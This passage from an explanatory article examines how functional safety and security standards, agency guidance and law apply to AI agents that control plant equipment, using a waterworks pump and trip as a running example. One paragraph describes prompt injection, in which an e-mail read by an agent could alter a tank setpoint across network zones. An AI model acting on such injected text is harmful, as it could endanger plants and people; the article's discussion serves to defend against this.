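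### What IEC 61511 adds for process plants

IEC 61511 applies the same approach to refineries, chemical works and similar plants. Its 2016 edition requires owners to keep the ordinary control system separate enough from the safety instrumented system that a failure of one does not compromise the other. An agent that runs the pump belongs to the ordinary control system, and the standard limits how much an owner may claim for that system. The owner may not assume that it fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours:

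0.00001 × 8,760 ≈ 0.088 dangerous failures a year

or one in about 11 years. With a trip whose PFD is 0.002, the best figure that the owner could claim is one overflow in 5,700 years.

That figure has to be justified. With the same trip, three incident-free years would support a claim no better than one overflow in 500 years, so a better figure requires other evidence.

An owner can claim at most a tenfold risk reduction for protection that runs on the ordinary control system. That limit would apply to a command filter on an ordinary plant computer, however well the filter works. To claim a larger reduction, the owner would have to build the filter to the standard's requirements for safety systems, which is feasible because a filter can be conventional software.

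Before anyone modifies the safety system, the owner must analyse how the change would affect safety and authorise it. IEC 61511 also requires owners to compare the number of demands on the system in operation with the number they assumed in the risk assessment. This comparison could catch an update that makes an agent trigger the trip more often, although it would take a while if the trip normally acts once in ten years.

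### Zones and conduits

Under IEC 62443, a series of security standards for industrial control systems, owners divide a plant into zones of equipment with similar security needs. Communication paths called conduits connect the zones. Each zone has a target security level, from 1 (protection against accidental misuse) to 4 (protection against skilled attackers with extensive resources).

At the waterworks, the PLC and the pump could form one zone, the trip another and the agent a third. The conduit between the agent and the PLC might let the agent change a single setpoint and nothing else. The conduit between the trip and the agent might carry data only from the trip to the agent. The series' 2020 part on risk assessment requires owners to separate safety equipment from other equipment or treat the whole combined zone as safety-related. Connecting an agent directly to the trip could therefore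 bring much of the control network under stricter rules.

Zones limit where an agent can send commands, but the security levels are defined by the kind of intruder a system must resist, so they don't address an agent that has permission to lower the setpoint. If that agent sends a harmful command, the conduit will still carry it.

Language models can also weaken the separation between zones. CISA and its partners list prompt injection, in which text that the model reads acts as an instruction, among the risks of AI in plants. If the agent reads e-mails on the business network and can change the tank's setpoint, a stranger's e-mail may influence the pump even if that network has no direct connection to the pump's network.

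### How TR 5469 classifies AI

ISO/IEC sort AI by its role in a safety function, which they call its usage level:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example at the waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Can make decisions within a safety system | A neural network decides when to trip the pump |
| A2 | Works within a safety system but cannot make its decisions | A model looks for signs of wear in the float switch |
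| B1 and B2 | Helps only to develop a safety system | A language model drafts the trip's logic |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | An agent runs the pump |
| D | Is outside the safety function and cannot affect it | A model forecasts next month's electricity bill |

They also sort AI by how far existing methods can assure it. Existing functional safety standards are enough for Class I. Class II needs additional methods, such as extra testing and supervision. Nobody yet knows a suitable set of methods for Class III. One system can contain parts from different classes. For example, the code libraries under a neural network may be in Class I, while a deep-learning model is more likely to be in Class II or III.

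The classification is strict even about ordinary control. An agent that runs the pump falls under level C because it raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system, which is ISO/IEC's example of that level. A language model that runs the pump is probably Class III, since nobody can specify or test its behaviour in the way that Class II requires. When ISO/IEC published the report in 2024, it knew of no appropriate methods for Class III at any level from A1 to C.

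An owner could try to reduce the agent to level D, where existing safety concepts are enough for every class. This requires "sufficient segregation and behaviour control". Separate wiring for the trip would not be enough alone, because the agent could still fill the tank to the upper switch every week. A command filter might be enough if it kept demands on the trip rare whatever the agent did. The report leaves some room for judgement here, and its table is only an example classification, not a requirement.

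Level D is also the only level at which the table allows a model to keep learning during operation. Luo and colleagues' cooling agent would not have fitted any other level, because its developers retrained it every day.

### The next editions

ISO and IEC are turning the report into a series of technical specifications, ISO/IEC TS 22440. According to BSI, the British standards body, a joint working group of AI and functional safety experts is writing them. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body DIN, shows that Part 1 will set requirements for AI within a safety function, for conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI, and for AI that helps to develop safety functions. Part 3, which will contain examples, was a committee draft in spring 2026, and its comment period closed on 11 April, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional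 safety and AI systems*.

The third edition of IEC 61508 is further along. Voting on its general requirements closed on 13 November 2026, according to the record for IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026). The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

Under the 2025 draft, IEC 61508 would apply to Class I software, and to Class II software in combination with TS 22440. For Class III software, the draft provides safety integrity levels only for the hardware that runs it. The final wording may differ, but an owner could not use this draft to justify a safety function performed by a Class III model. If the new edition appears before TS 22440 is complete, developers of Class II software will lack some of the rules they are supposed to follow.

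According to the IEC's summary, the software part of the new edition adds requirements for development tools and for regression testing, in which developers repeat old tests after a change. The tool requirements could matter for language models that write safety logic, such as an assistant that drafts the code for a trip.

### What the security agencies advise

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners has four principles: understand AI, consider whether the plant needs it, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes. Its advice on testing, monitoring and fallback follows from the last two. Under the second, the agencies advise owners to check whether an established technology would do the job before they buy a more complex one.

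In their fictional example, a company wants AI to predict failures of an industrial generator 30 days in advance. Before recommending the purchase, it sets targets, including 25 per cent less downtime and 15 per cent lower maintenance costs, and requires that false alarms be rare. The system advises on maintenance and does not control the generator.

The advice to "limit" active control by AI without a human in the loop is not a ban. The agencies almost rule out language models for safety decisions, but they list maintaining a known safe state among the uses for small pre-trained models in PLCs. So they seem to object more to unpredictable models than to any use of AI near a safety function.

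The guidance also asks suppliers to list the software components in their products, explain where the AI models run, and tell customers if they discover that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. These warnings would help a waterworks learn of flaws that have so far appeared only at other sites, which it cannot do on its own.

NCSC-NZ's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), published on 1 May by six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, deals mainly with agents built on language models. It covers attacks on agents and risks from their own behaviour and from the systems they connect to. However, it focuses on office and business computing, and the document that plant owners have on industrial equipment covers AI in general rather than agents in particular.

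Neither document is binding. CISA and its partners state that their guidance is voluntary. They also acknowledge that current international AI standards are mostly designed for IT, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards of critical infrastructure.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes the most direct legal duties. It classifies AI as high-risk if it is meant as a safety component in managing or operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation, build in logging, and design the system so that people can oversee and stop it. Plants that use such a system must assign competent people to oversee it. Chemical production is not on this list, although other product-safety laws may apply to it.

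It is unclear whether the tank's agent counts as a safety component under the Act, which defines one as a component that performs a safety function or that endangers people or property if it fails. An agent that can overflow a tank might meet the second condition. But the Act's introductory text describes the safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that protect it directly and are not necessary for it to function. A pump controller is necessary, so on that reading the agent would not be a safety component.

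The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the start to 2 December 2027 at the latest for critical infrastructure, so owners should check the date in the current text.

North American electricity companies must follow rules on software changes, whether or not the software is AI. The reliability standard CIP-010-4 requires the most important control centres to test changes before putting them into use, where technically feasible. They can use a test system, or test on the live one in a way that minimises adverse effects. If they use a test system, they must record how it differs from the live one.

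This is sensible, but it would miss much of what can go wrong with an agent, because the test has to show that the security controls still work, not that the agent still makes good decisions. The rule also refers to the software installed at the site, so the duty to test may not apply when a supplier replaces a model in its own cloud.

US nuclear rules come closer to limiting an agent's authority. They have long allowed only licensed operators to handle a reactor's controls. Other equipment that can affect the reactor's power may operate only with the knowledge and consent of an operator at the controls. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has been revising its regulations under a presidential order of May 2025, so the wording may change.

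### Should AI advise, control or protect?

These documents support quite different answers to how much authority an agent should have. The most cautious is that AI should only advise, and CISA and its partners come closest to this without fully adopting it. The best argument for it is that the owner has to prove very little about the model, because if the agent cannot send commands, a strange answer does no harm until a person acts on it. In slow processes, advice can also deliver part of the benefit, as Evonik's steam savings suggest. Limiting AI to advice also keeps responsibility clear, since the agencies hold that people are ultimately responsible for functional safety. But the protection depends on how well a person checks the advice, and nobody can properly check hundreds of recommendations a day.

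Others would let AI act within limits enforced by independent, conventional protection. Google and Yokogawa have worked roughly this way. ISO/IEC also supports the approach, arguing that a design that tolerates failures is better than one that relies only on improving the AI. The main advantage of the approach, as with Simplex, is that engineers verify the protection instead of the agent. It treats the AI like an ordinary controller, which plants have always assumed will sometimes fail.

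These limits are hard to set, though. ISO/IEC warn that simple limits can constrain a model so much that it just imitates the limiter and brings no benefit. Looser limits make the system rely more on the trip, and no limit protects against a hazard that the engineers did not consider.

The most permissive view is that AI may itself perform safety functions once suitable assurance exists. The IEC committee's draft allows this for Class II software, and the working group on TS 22440 is writing the requirements. EU law also allows for it. From 20 January 2027, the Machinery Regulation requires an independent body to assess machine-learning safety components whose behaviour can evolve.

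Its supporters can point out that some hazards have no simple sensor. A float switch can detect high water, but detecting a person in a vehicle's path may take a camera and a neural network, as in an automotive example from ISO/IEC. In a plant, a similar network might spot a worker near a moving machine. If the alternative is an operator who fails once in ten demands, the network only has to fail less often. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its probability of failure on demand is below 0.1, it would have to pass about 29 independent tests without a failure.

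Running that many tests is feasible, but they count only if they resemble real emergencies in lighting, clothing, dirt on the lens and anything else that affects the network's output. A PFD of 0.01 requires about 300 tests, and someone has to think of more unusual situations to include.

A plant could follow all of these views at once by using a language model to advise on maintenance, a trained controller to run a pump within limits, and a camera to stop a machine. The disagreement about each task is mostly over evidence that hardly anyone has published.

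The case for limiting an agent to advice depends on how often operators reject bad advice. A plant could measure this on a training simulator by mixing known errors into the agent's recommendations. If operators caught nine in ten errors, their checking would reduce the risk from bad advice by a factor of ten, which is the most IEC 61511 allows a plant to claim for protection provided by its ordinary control system. If they caught only one in five, the risk would fall by only a fifth.

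The case for letting an agent control equipment within limits depends on how often the agent creates a situation where the protection system must act, and how often the cause of that situation also disables the protection system. Companies that already run agents in closed-loop control could publish counts of trips, blocked commands and operator takeovers, along with hours of operation.

The case for AI in safety functions depends on whether good test results predict performance in real emergencies. ISO/IEC note that statistical claims about a model assume that the test data are similar enough to the data it will receive in use. Supporters believe developers can show this similarity for one narrow task at a time. Sceptics reply that real emergencies are too rare to confirm it, and they are probably right about a trip that acts once in ten years. A camera system that stops a machine several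 times a week would provide enough evidence much sooner.
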